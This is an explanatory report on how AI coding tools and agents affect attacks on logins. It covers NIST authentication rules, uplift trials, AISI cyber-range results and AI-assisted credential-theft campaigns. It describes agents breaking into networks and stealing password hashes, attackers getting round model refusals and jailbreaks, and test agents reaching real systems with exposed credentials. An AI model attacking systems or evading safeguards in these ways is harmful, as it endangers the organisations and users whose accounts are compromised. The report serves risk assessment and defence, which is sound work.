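# AI-generated code, automation and attacks on identity and authentication systems

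## How logins are checked, and what it would mean to lower the barrier

Authentication is how a computer system checks that a person, device or program is who or what it claims to be. A credential is anything presented to pass this check, such as a password, a code from a phone or a cryptographic key. These checks protect email, bank accounts and medical records, and a person who gets past one can usually do whatever the rightful user could.

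Since ChatGPT's release in 2022, attackers have had access to AI models that write software on request. The more capable models can work as coding agents, which write code, run it, read the result and try again with little human help. Researchers disagree about whether this makes authentication easier to attack, for whom, and by how much. The evidence comes from a controlled trial, criminal campaigns, flaws that AI found in security software, and recent mathematics. The account below uses only published findings and leaves out code, commands and attack instructions.

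### From password to session token

NIST, the US government's standards agency, publishes rules for how logins to federal systems should work. The current edition, *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), is a convenient model for a careful service, though real services can fall well short of it.

When someone logs in to an email account, the service checks whether the password she types matches the one she chose earlier. A well-designed service stores a hash of the password, not the password itself. A hash is the output of a calculation that is easy to run but impractical to reverse. Before hashing, the service combines the password with a random value called a salt, so that two people who chose the same password end up with different hashes. At each login, the service repeats the calculation on what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

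The crudest attack is to guess the password. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* lets a service allow at most 100 consecutive wrong attempts on one account before it disables the credential. The service must also require at least 15 characters when the password is the only proof of identity, and reject passwords that are common or have already leaked. Guessing is far easier for an attacker who has stolen the file of password hashes, because the service can no longer limit the attempts. Services can defend against this by making the hash calculation deliberately slow, so that each guess takes longer.

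An attacker often does not need to guess a password. Malicious software on the user's computer can steal it by recording it as she types. The attacker can also trick her into typing it into a website that imitates the real one, which is called phishing.

Two-factor authentication adds a second proof to the password. NIST sorts proofs into something the user knows, something the user has and something the user is, such as a fingerprint. The two proofs should come from different groups so that one theft does not expose both. A common second proof is a six-digit code. With an authenticator app, the phone and the service hold the same secret key. Each combines the key with the current time and shortens the result to a few digits, and the service checks that the two codes match. The code changes at least every two minutes and works only once. With text messages, the service sends the phone a random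 code, which expires within ten minutes. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have about a one in ten thousand chance of success, and NIST considered odds like these when it set its limit on attempts.

Codes do much less against deception. The user types the digits in by hand, and nothing in them ties them to the site that asked. A fake site can therefore pass a fresh code on to the real service and log in with it. For this reason NIST does not count any hand-typed code as phishing-resistant, a term for methods whose proof is useless to a fake site that collects or relays it. NIST also lists the threat of an attacker who deceives the mobile operator instead of the user, persuading it to redirect her number so that he receives her text messages. Some services ask the user to tap "approve" on her phone instead of typing a code, and attackers have responded by sending repeated prompts until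 she approves one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts a tap alone and requires the user to transfer a code from one device to the other.

Passwords and app codes both require the service to store something that helps a thief. For app codes, this is the key that produces them, so anyone who copies the key can produce the codes too. A digital signature avoids this problem. The user's device holds a private key, which never has to leave it, and the service holds a matching public key. At login, the service sends a fresh random number, called the challenge, and the device uses the private key to compute a signature from it. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine but can't use that key to make one. A thief who copies the service's records therefore gets nothing to log in with, and an old signature can't be reused because the next challenge will be different. Passkeys,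 which are login credentials whose signatures are valid for one site only, work this way, and so do certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a named site, person or device. These methods are safe only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one and the code that checks signatures actually verifies them.

Attackers can target that code and the rest of the login software. Some flaws are programming errors, while others are logic flaws, where the code runs as written but relies on a wrong assumption about whom or what to trust. NIST warns against one such assumption when it says that a password must never be enough to obtain a new list of backup codes. If a service allowed this, anyone with the password could get the codes that serve as the second factor, so the account would in effect be protected by the password alone.

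If users had to repeat all these steps for every page, they would look for ways around them. So once the login succeeds, the service issues a session token, a random secret that the browser stores, usually as a cookie, and sends with each later request. NIST's *Session Management* requires that the token be at least 64 bits long, to defeat guessing, and that it expire. Ordinarily, the service treats whoever holds the token as the user, so a thief who copies it needs neither the password nor the phone, however strong the second factor was. NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, guidance to an earlier edition, rates a hijacked session as at least as damaging as a failure of the login itself. In an emerging alternative, device-bound session credentials, the browser proves that it holds a secret without sending it. The browser can keep that secret in protected storage, which is harder for malware to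 reach.

Users who lose their phone or forget their password need another way to recover their account. NIST describes account recovery as the weak point of many systems. The service has few ways left to verify who is asking, call centres are expensive, and cheaper substitutes are often less secure. If a member of staff handles the request, an attacker can try to persuade that person to grant access.

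These routes require very different amounts of software. An attacker can talk a help desk into resetting an account with just a phone call. Relaying a code through a fake site requires a program that handles two connections at once, and finding a logic flaw requires a person or program that can read code closely. A tool that writes programs should therefore matter more at some points in a login than at others.

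### The four parts of the barrier

The barrier is whatever stops someone who wants to attack a login from doing so. It can be split into skill, time, money and scale.

Attacks take skill and time, which limits who attempts them. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), most stages of a cyberattack, from picking targets to writing the deceptive message, used to need skilled people, and AI that replaces them could lead to far more attacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes estimating how long a harmful act takes and how much time novices are willing to spend on it, then working out how many would persist. A tool that shortens the work would keep some of them from giving up.

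Attackers can pay for services instead of relying on their own skill and time. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) explain in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that hacking tools were hard to use, so a trade grew up in helping buyers run them, and producers eventually found it more profitable to sell the finished service than the tool. This is known as cybercrime-as-a-service. Hughes and colleagues also identify dull work as a main constraint on scale, the number of targets one attacker can handle. That work consists of administration, dealing with customers, and cashing out, which means turning stolen access into spendable money.

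The four can change independently. A model might save a professional many hours but be of no use to a beginner. It might also let a gang that used to attack five firms attack fifty, without improving its members' skills.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the risk from a given type of attack more formally, using four quantities: how many people attempt it, how often each of them tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Together, these give an expected yearly loss, which is estimated first without AI and then with it. AI can increase the loss through efficacy uplift (attempts succeed more often), volume uplift (there are more attempts) or target uplift (attackers can take on larger and better defended victims). The AI models of the time raised the estimated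 risk in seven of nine scenarios. No single quantity accounted for most of the rise, and AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers.

The figures deserve little weight. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, but for estimates at scale the project used language models to simulate experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Separating the quantities is still useful, because "AI helps attackers" can mean that there are more attackers, that they try more often or that they succeed more often, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

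### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other tools they would have used. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its language models, already included this comparison, defining uplift as the extra risk from a new technology compared with existing ones such as web search. Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised trial, in which people are assigned by chance to work with or without the AI system, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues explain in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026).

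Suppose that 20 in 100 novices can complete an attack with a search engine, 30 can with a model, and 30 can with a phishing kit, which is ready-made software for tricking people out of their credentials. The model's uplift is then ten percentage points over the search engine and zero over the kit. Both figures are correct, but for attacks on logins the fairer comparison includes the kits and services already on sale, because an attacker without a model would be unlikely to start from scratch.

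Developers have written the comparison into their safety rules, though loosely. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its danger level for hacking at the point where a model gives a person with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of the subject "material uplift" beyond publicly available research and tools. The framework does not define "material", so two people could read the same trial and disagree about whether the model had reached that level.

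Trials have their own difficulties. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies in cybersecurity and several other fields. Some studies gave the comparison group only a search engine, while others gave it human experts or different software, and the size of the uplift depends on that choice. Studies use students and professionals as participants because real criminals do not volunteer. Practice with AI also matters. One interviewee expected a complete newcomer to show little uplift at first, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. Another pointed out that a trial follows one route to an attack, so finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. Results also become outdated quickly because the models change and people get better at using them.

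### Four premises and their weak points

The argument that AI-written code lowers the barrier to attacking logins rests on four premises:

1. These attacks need software that many would-be attackers cannot write.
2. Models can write it.
3. Writing it was what held attackers back.
4. Defenders do not gain as much from the same models.

If all of these conditions hold, more people can attack logins and more of the attacks succeed. If programming was never the obstacle, even models that write excellent code could change little. If defenders gain as much as attackers, there may be many more attempts but about the same number of break-ins.

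Much of the evidence against the first three comes from what criminals write to one another. Hughes and colleagues studied more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They found that models mostly saved time for people who could already program, while those with little skill got more out of old scripts. The main analysis stops in January 2026. In the following months, the researchers saw many forum members adopt Anthropic's Claude for coding, but beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of AI tools. This evidence is partial, because the study does not cover organised crime groups or states, and people with a method that works have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues answer that sellers of criminal tools would have every reason to advertise real gains, and that they found few such advertisements.

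The first premise conflates needing software with needing to write it. According to Hughes and colleagues, most cybercrime already uses scripts, templates and services made by others. Beginners who could not program were able to commit cybercrime before code-generating models existed.

A program written by a model may run but still fail against a defended service, and a user who cannot read the code will not know which part to fix. Models also refuse many requests for such software, and from late 2024 forum members reported that ways around the refusals were getting harder to find and often stopped working within days. Coding agents reduce the first problem because they test and repair their own code, but they do not prevent refusals.

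It is harder to say what held attackers back. Turning a stolen login into money takes servers, accounts, accomplices and some care to avoid the police. Hughes and colleagues consider programming a fairly marginal skill in the cybercrime economy, so making code easier to produce could leave the main constraint in place. But an agent that took over the administrative work would lower the barrier even if it never wrote a new attack.

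*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) makes a good argument for the premise about defenders. Attackers can adapt to a defence as soon as they meet it, whereas defenders who find a flaw must make a fix that is safe to apply to systems that have to keep running. This is hardest for the organisations that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes as under-resourced and dependent on old systems. These organisations face stronger attackers and cannot absorb AI defences.

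The abilities that make a model useful to an attacker, such as reading code and searching without tiring, are just as useful to a defender. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests between AI agents in which the defending side patched 54.3% of the flaws and the attacking side got in 28.3% of the time. The difference was no longer statistically significant once defenders also had to keep the service available and stop every intrusion. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also says AI can be a net gain for security, provided that defenders adopt it at least as fast as attackers do. That condition matters a great deal because patching is harder outside a contest. A hospital with one overworked administrator, for example, has to find out first whether a patch will stop the appointment system from working.

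## A randomised trial of novice attackers, and a retest with coding agents

A randomised trial can measure how much AI helps attackers more directly than posts on criminal forums, which show what attackers say about AI but not how they would have done without it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned such a trial from the nonprofit research organisation RAND. In May, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported little clear benefit from AI. The models in the trial were already old by then, and in June some of the same researchers reported that a coding agent had solved every challenge the participants had struggled with.

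### The trial with chatbots

The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half formed control groups that worked without AI. The researchers also grouped participants by skill to compare AI's effect on novices with its effect on technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

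All participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of tasks building up to a complete attack. The tasks involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The format came from capture-the-flag contests, in which a player attacks a deliberately vulnerable system and proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text.

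Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so completion rates are a weak measure of how much the AI helped. If no one in either group finishes, the measured uplift is zero, whether the AI was useless or got people most of the way through.

On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points. Aguirre and colleagues see this as a possible sign of skill levelling, in which AI helps weak performers more than strong ones. But the estimates for complete chains were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

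It may seem odd that a gap of 18 points could be due to chance. An illustration with invented group sizes shows how. Suppose that 40 novices work without AI and 12 of them (30%) finish, while 40 others work with AI and 19 of them (about 48%) finish. The usual measure of how far such a difference varies by luck is its standard error:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 40) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 percentage points

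The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 21 points, either side of the estimate, so the true effect could lie anywhere from about −3 to +39 points. If four of the 19 successful AI users had failed, the gap would have been less than 8 points.

With the same completion rates, a trial would need roughly 110 novices in each group to have a four in five chance of a significant result. RAND's trial had 157 people across both skill levels, so it was likely to miss a real effect of this size. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain. If the technical groups also had about 40 people each, the 13-point gap between the two uplifts would have an interval of about −17 to +43 points. The trial gives weak evidence that chatbots helped novices more than technical participants, and it can't rule out that they helped novices a great deal.

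Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. The figures also cover only people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish who otherwise would not have, their long times would have raised the AI group's average, and the ratios would understate how much time AI saved.

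AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding uplift, and suggest that AI gave people basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. This could increase the number of attackers, because many would-be attackers presumably give up early. It has less effect on how much damage a beginner can do, since the novices in the trial mostly got stuck later. The researchers therefore advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers and to keep patching known flaws.

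### The retest with an agent

For the retest in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The researchers gave simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and intervened only when processes stopped responding.

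A chatbot user has to decide what to ask, run the program it suggests and work out what the output means. A novice can go wrong at every step, for instance by missing the one line of an error message that explains the failure. A coding agent carries out these steps itself, so the user only has to install it, give it a goal and restart it if it hangs. Sperisen and colleagues think installation may still put off some non-technical people, but note that a chatbot can help with that too.

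In the chatbot trial, uplift depended on how well a person and a model worked together. When the agent does nearly everything, uplift mostly reflects the model's own ability, so practice in using AI should matter less.

The researchers ran the agent themselves in the retest, so it did not test novices. A real novice might have given the agent a worse goal or failed to notice that it had stopped. The researchers also used newer models as well as an agent, so the retest cannot show how much each contributed. One model used progress that a different model had left on the target, which made its run easier and saved time and money compared with starting on a fresh system. Sperisen and colleagues warn that an agent might similarly exploit what an earlier intruder left on a company's computers after an incomplete clean-up.

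None of this undermines the main result, which is that people with eight hours and a chatbot mostly failed at the harder challenges, and a coding agent solved them in less than an hour a few months later.

Anthropic argues that scaffolding, the code and tools around a model, will increasingly separate dangerous attackers from the rest because it lets a model carry out one stage of an attack after another. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk groups, but they stood out because they used an agent to coordinate the work.

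Only the winning team came close to solving every challenge in the 2025 hacking contest at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco. In 2026, 16 teams solved every challenge, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), and the top ten had fully automated the process. The challenges were not much easier than the year before.

The results from NeuroGrid, a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, were more mixed. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* gives figures for 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision and 958 that did not. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others. The calculation above gives an interval of about 18 to 36 points for this difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the teams chose whether to use AI, and those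 that did may have been better to begin with.

Help Net Security also reports that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, which fits the idea of skill levelling. But SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Skill therefore still mattered in that contest, even with agents. The RAND retest suggests that skill mattered much less once the models had improved, at least for challenges of this difficulty.

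### Harder targets in late 2026

Sperisen and colleagues concluded that capture-the-flag challenges may soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. AISI uses larger tests called cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results for seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026 on two ranges: a company network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes 7. Each doubling of the computing power a model could use during the attack improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the gains had not levelled off. An attacker can therefore get further with the same model just by paying for more computation.

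In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that also found flaws in security software, became the first model to complete the company range, known as The Last Ones. AISI reported in May that a newer version of the model had completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second range in 3 of 10. Both ranges were small, undefended networks, and the model started with access to them.

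AISI then built Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger protection. Experts reviewed its security design, and the builders did not plant a route for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

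The models received a goal and no advice on how to reach it. AISI reports that they treated the network as a research problem, tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These sums are far above RAND's $20, but an ordinary criminal could afford them.

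A misconfigured router made the task easier by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models had no login details, but as Thesis9 explains, they effectively started with a foothold. So the result mostly concerns what an attacker can do after getting inside. AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version.

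*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, covers 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware instead of a simulated company, again with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had rated easy, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. During the tests, it found several zero-days, which are flaws that attackers could use before the maker has a fix, including one in a widely used database system.

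Other developers also report progress, though no one has yet published Zero Energy results for their models. Anthropic, for example, described Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in its system card, the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.

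### How much of this applies to logins

Most of these tests provide little direct evidence about authentication. RAND's main results are for whole attack chains, and none of them isolates a task such as stealing a password or getting past a second factor. Passive test systems also have no real users who could fall for a fake login page or approve a prompt by mistake, and no help desk to deceive. The tests therefore leave out most of the deception that attackers use against logins, and apply mainly to attacks on the software.

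Zero Energy comes closest to this report's subject, because the models had to steal a credential. Their target was the stored password hash of the main administrator account in the company's research network. On Windows networks, an attacker can often use such a hash in place of the password. The network had single sign-on, which gives access to many services with one login, and a separate workstation for administrators. The models still got the hash in every completed run.

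However, Zorz reports that AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in a protected part of memory, because it did not work well inside the simulation, so the result cannot show how much that protection would have helped. The range also had no cloud identity provider, an outside service that checks logins on a company's behalf. AISI itself considers this unusual, because most organisations now rely on one. But Zero Energy was small and had none of the old, forgotten systems that often give attackers a way in.

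The irregularities in the setup matter less to me than the missing defenders.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond. The lack of a team matters especially when credentials are stolen, because a defender who notices the theft can disable the account, change the password and end open sessions. A watchful team would have many chances to do this during a 15-hour attack.

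It is much less clear whether the models could avoid being noticed. In Irregular's separate tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was much better at finding and exploiting flaws. This is only one set of tests, but it suggests that success against unmonitored networks may overstate the danger to monitored ones. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders. Such tests cost more, and their results will depend on how good the defenders are.

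### Refusals as a brake

AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which means members of the public would not get the same help. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and running separate programs to monitor for misuse.

In RAND's trial, refusals were more a nuisance than a barrier. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal. Of those, 40% (about one in five of all those with AI) needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down.

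Developers have since strengthened these measures. OpenAI tested its models on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do what it should refuse. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had good reason to tighten its rules, because by its own assessment Astra meets its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI, this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

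For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic instead uses classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, to detect cyber work and send it to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. This limits what an attacker gains from the newer model, but the attacker can still use the older model's abilities.

Refusals also hinder defenders, who need to find the same flaws in order to fix them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates, and that OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. How much refusals limit attackers therefore depends partly on how well OpenAI vets the people who request that version.

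Attackers can also use open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers, where no company can monitor the requests or close the account. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in AISI's internal cyber tests. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed to about four months on narrow tasks and seven on cyber ranges, according to The Decoder, though AISI considers the range figure less certain because it is based on fewer scenarios. AISI also cautioned that open models might not match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap has stayed about the same, the open models of December 2026 are roughly level with closed models from between May and August. In that case they could probably solve RAND's challenges, which publicly available models had solved by April. On these figures, refusals by the leading companies delay attackers by months.

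The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to ready-made hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It says none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new.

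Agents in laboratory tests have also found easy ways in. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. Even an agent that can do original research doesn't need to if it can find a working password. The criminals who used AI tools against FortiGate firewalls also looked for weak logins.

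## Two credential theft campaigns run with AI tools

A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls often also let remote staff connect to the internal network through a VPN, an encrypted link from their own computer. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker with modest skills used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 of these devices in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the campaign, which Amazon's security researchers investigated. Amazon published it two days after the last activity it had seen, according to Field Effect's *Low‑skill threat actor leverages AI in FortiGate intrusion activity* (2026).

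In September, Google reported on a different attacker, whose AI agents collected thousands of credentials in less than six hours. Both attackers relied on known techniques. AI seems mostly to have helped them reach more victims of the kind they could already reach. There is less sign that it made them skilled enough to reach victims who had been too well defended before.

### How one guessed password exposed a network

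Administrators change a firewall's settings through a management page with its own login. AWS advises keeping this page off the public internet, or at least limiting access to known addresses. The attacker's software searched for management pages that anyone could open and tried commonly reused passwords. If one worked and the device did not require a second factor, the attacker could log in. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited any flaw in the FortiGate software.

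A second factor would probably have stopped most of these logins. Even a texted code might have been enough, because the attacker was guessing passwords and had no user to trick into sharing the code. NIST's limit of 100 failed attempts would have helped less, since an attacker who tries a few common passwords on each of many devices never reaches the limit.

The attacker then copied the firewall's settings file, which contained administrators' credentials, a map of the internal network and VPN users' passwords. Unlike a service that keeps only salted hashes, the firewall stored the VPN passwords in a form that the attacker could recover, so one weak administrator password could expose every VPN user's password.

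With those passwords, the attacker could connect to the VPN like any employee. The next target was usually Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and logins on Windows networks. In several organisations, the attacker copied the whole credential database. In at least one of them, the password for the most powerful administrator account either was easy to guess or also appeared in the firewall's settings file.

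The attacker also targeted backup servers, which often hold powerful credentials. AWS suspects the attacker was preparing for ransomware, because criminals who plan to lock a company's files and demand a ransom want to destroy the backups first.

The figure of 600 is a count of devices. The number of organisations affected could be lower or higher, because some of the firewalls appeared to belong to a single large organisation and others to companies that manage firewalls for many customers. AWS does not say how many victims lost their full credential database, which is a much more serious loss than a firewall password. The attacker does not seem to have chosen the victims for who they were. TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* points out that they had little in common apart from a FortiGate firewall that could be reached from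 the internet.

### What the AI services contributed

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. The attacker used one to write most of the software, plan attacks and help with everyday tasks, and the other for extra advice on moving around inside a particular network. The attacker once gave an AI service the complete layout of a victim's network, including working credentials, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach the remaining systems.

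The plans included expected success rates, time estimates and ranked lists of tasks. They also cited academic research on AI agents that hack. AWS takes these citations as a sign that the attacker follows the field, but the model may have added them without being asked.

Much of the AI-written software did routine work. It sorted the stolen settings files, extracted the passwords, connected to VPNs, coordinated the scanning and displayed the results. AWS says so many different tools would normally point to a well-resourced development team, but it believes one person or a very small group produced them all.

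AWS recognised the AI-written code partly by its style. The comments only repeated the names of the functions they were supposed to explain. The programs had a simple structure, but a surprising amount of effort had gone into making their output look neat. They read structured data by searching for pieces of text, which is unreliable, and contained empty placeholders for documentation. They worked for the attacker's immediate purpose but broke on unusual input.

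Style alone would be weak evidence, because inexperienced programmers make the same mistakes. But the attacker had also left AI-generated attack plans, source code and victims' data unencrypted on a server that anyone could open, so AWS could see how the attacker used the AI services and what went wrong.

### Where the attacker failed

The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. The notes on the server record repeated failures because the owner had already patched the flaw, the service was not reachable, or the flaw did not affect that version of the operating system. At one organisation the attacker did breach, the final notes describe the most important systems as "well-protected".

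The AI services produced technically correct commands, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. AWS found that the attacker could not compile the source code of custom exploits into programs that run, or work out why an exploit had failed. When a target was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one. AWS rates the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium.

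This looks a lot like the RAND trial, where novices with chatbots mostly got stuck at the later stages. With a coding agent, the same person might get further today. But if the owner has patched a flaw, the agent has to find another way in.

Moving on makes sense for an attacker with hundreds of other targets. A company can therefore protect itself from this kind of attacker with fairly ordinary precautions, though the attacker will then spend the time on someone else.

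### How cheaper attempts produce more victims

A simple calculation shows how an attacker can gain scale without gaining skill. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from AWS. Suppose that one exposed device in 1,000 accepts a common password, and that the attacker makes one attempt on each device:

break-ins = attempts × success rate

600 = 600,000 × 0.001

Trying the devices by hand, at one a minute, would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. A program that tries ten a second would finish in less than 17 hours. The program is no more likely than a person to get past any particular login, and it still fails on 999 of every 1,000 devices.

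The cost per victim also falls. If an attempt costs one cent, a break-in costs $10 on average. Cutting the cost of an attempt to a hundredth of a cent reduces the cost of a break-in to ten cents, which makes it worth attacking organisations with very little to steal.

Greater skill would raise the success rate instead. An attacker who learned to get past a second factor, for example, could break into devices that had been safe however many times they were attacked. Murray and colleagues call these two effects volume uplift and efficacy uplift. The difference matters to defenders because a measure that brings the success rate close to zero protects against 600,000 attempts about as well as against 600. Additional volume also stops helping once the attacker has tried every exposed device.

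However, programs that try passwords automatically are much older than language models. AI may have saved this attacker more time after the login. If reading a settings file and deciding what to do with it took half an hour (again an invented figure), 600 files would take 300 hours, or nearly eight hours a day for the campaign's 39 days. Software that sorts the files automatically would remove most of this work, and AI made such software easy to get.

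### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report on how attackers use AI, includes a case from the second quarter of the year. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, traced it to an attacker who was probably after money.

The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud environment, the computers and storage it rents from a provider. From there, the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign to collect other organisations' credentials. The six hours cover these three steps but do not seem to include the break-in, which comes first in SecurityBrief Asia's account.

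According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. The attacker had prepared text files in advance as playbooks for scanning and collecting credentials, so some of the work may have been done before the six hours began.

A person chose the goal and broke into the cloud environment, but once the campaign was running, the agents managed the scans and fixed errors without an operator. They also switched between internet addresses, which makes traffic harder to block. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses.

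CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers were struck by how quickly and independently the agents combined existing hacking techniques. They did not think the attacker had used any new ones. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says the attack's speed and scale would normally suggest a larger group with more resources.

A stolen credential may be out of date or give access to very little, so thousands of stolen credentials do not necessarily mean thousands of break-ins. But attackers can also automate checking them. Google found a separate system called Recon on another exposed server, with a dashboard that could sort and test more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services.

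A second factor may not protect credentials of this kind. Programs often log in to cloud services with a long secret key, and no one is there to type in a code from a phone. Like a session token, the key usually works for whoever holds it. CyberInsider advises giving each key as little access as possible, replacing any that have leaked and watching for unusual use.

A cloud break-in can also give the attacker computing power. SiliconANGLE reports that in April an attacker used an exposed access token to start powerful graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, at the victim's expense. Google suspects a China-linked group of installing open-weight models in its victims' cloud systems, where the group pays nothing for computing and no AI company can see its prompts.

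### What Google reported in November

In September Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack in use. News outlets worded this differently, and whether it is still true depends on the wording. SiliconANGLE reported that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reported that Google had seen no fully autonomous end-to-end attack. CyberInsider's narrower version covered only systems that find and exploit zero-days.

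Ten weeks later, Google reported that its researchers had found a system they call exploit_agent on an exposed server, and said attackers had crossed "a significant threshold". Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the system continually compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch. The changes can reveal the flaw that the patch was meant to fix. The system then drafts an exploit and runs it without needing human approval.

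The broader versions of the September statement therefore no longer hold. CyberInsider's version might still hold, because exploit_agent starts from flaws that the maker has already fixed. Security researchers call these flaws n-days, and they remain dangerous to anyone who has not installed the patch. Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on n-days than to search for zero-days, because they can use the patch to locate the flaw. Google's May report had already described criminals using AI to build a zero-day exploit, but not a system that ran without them.

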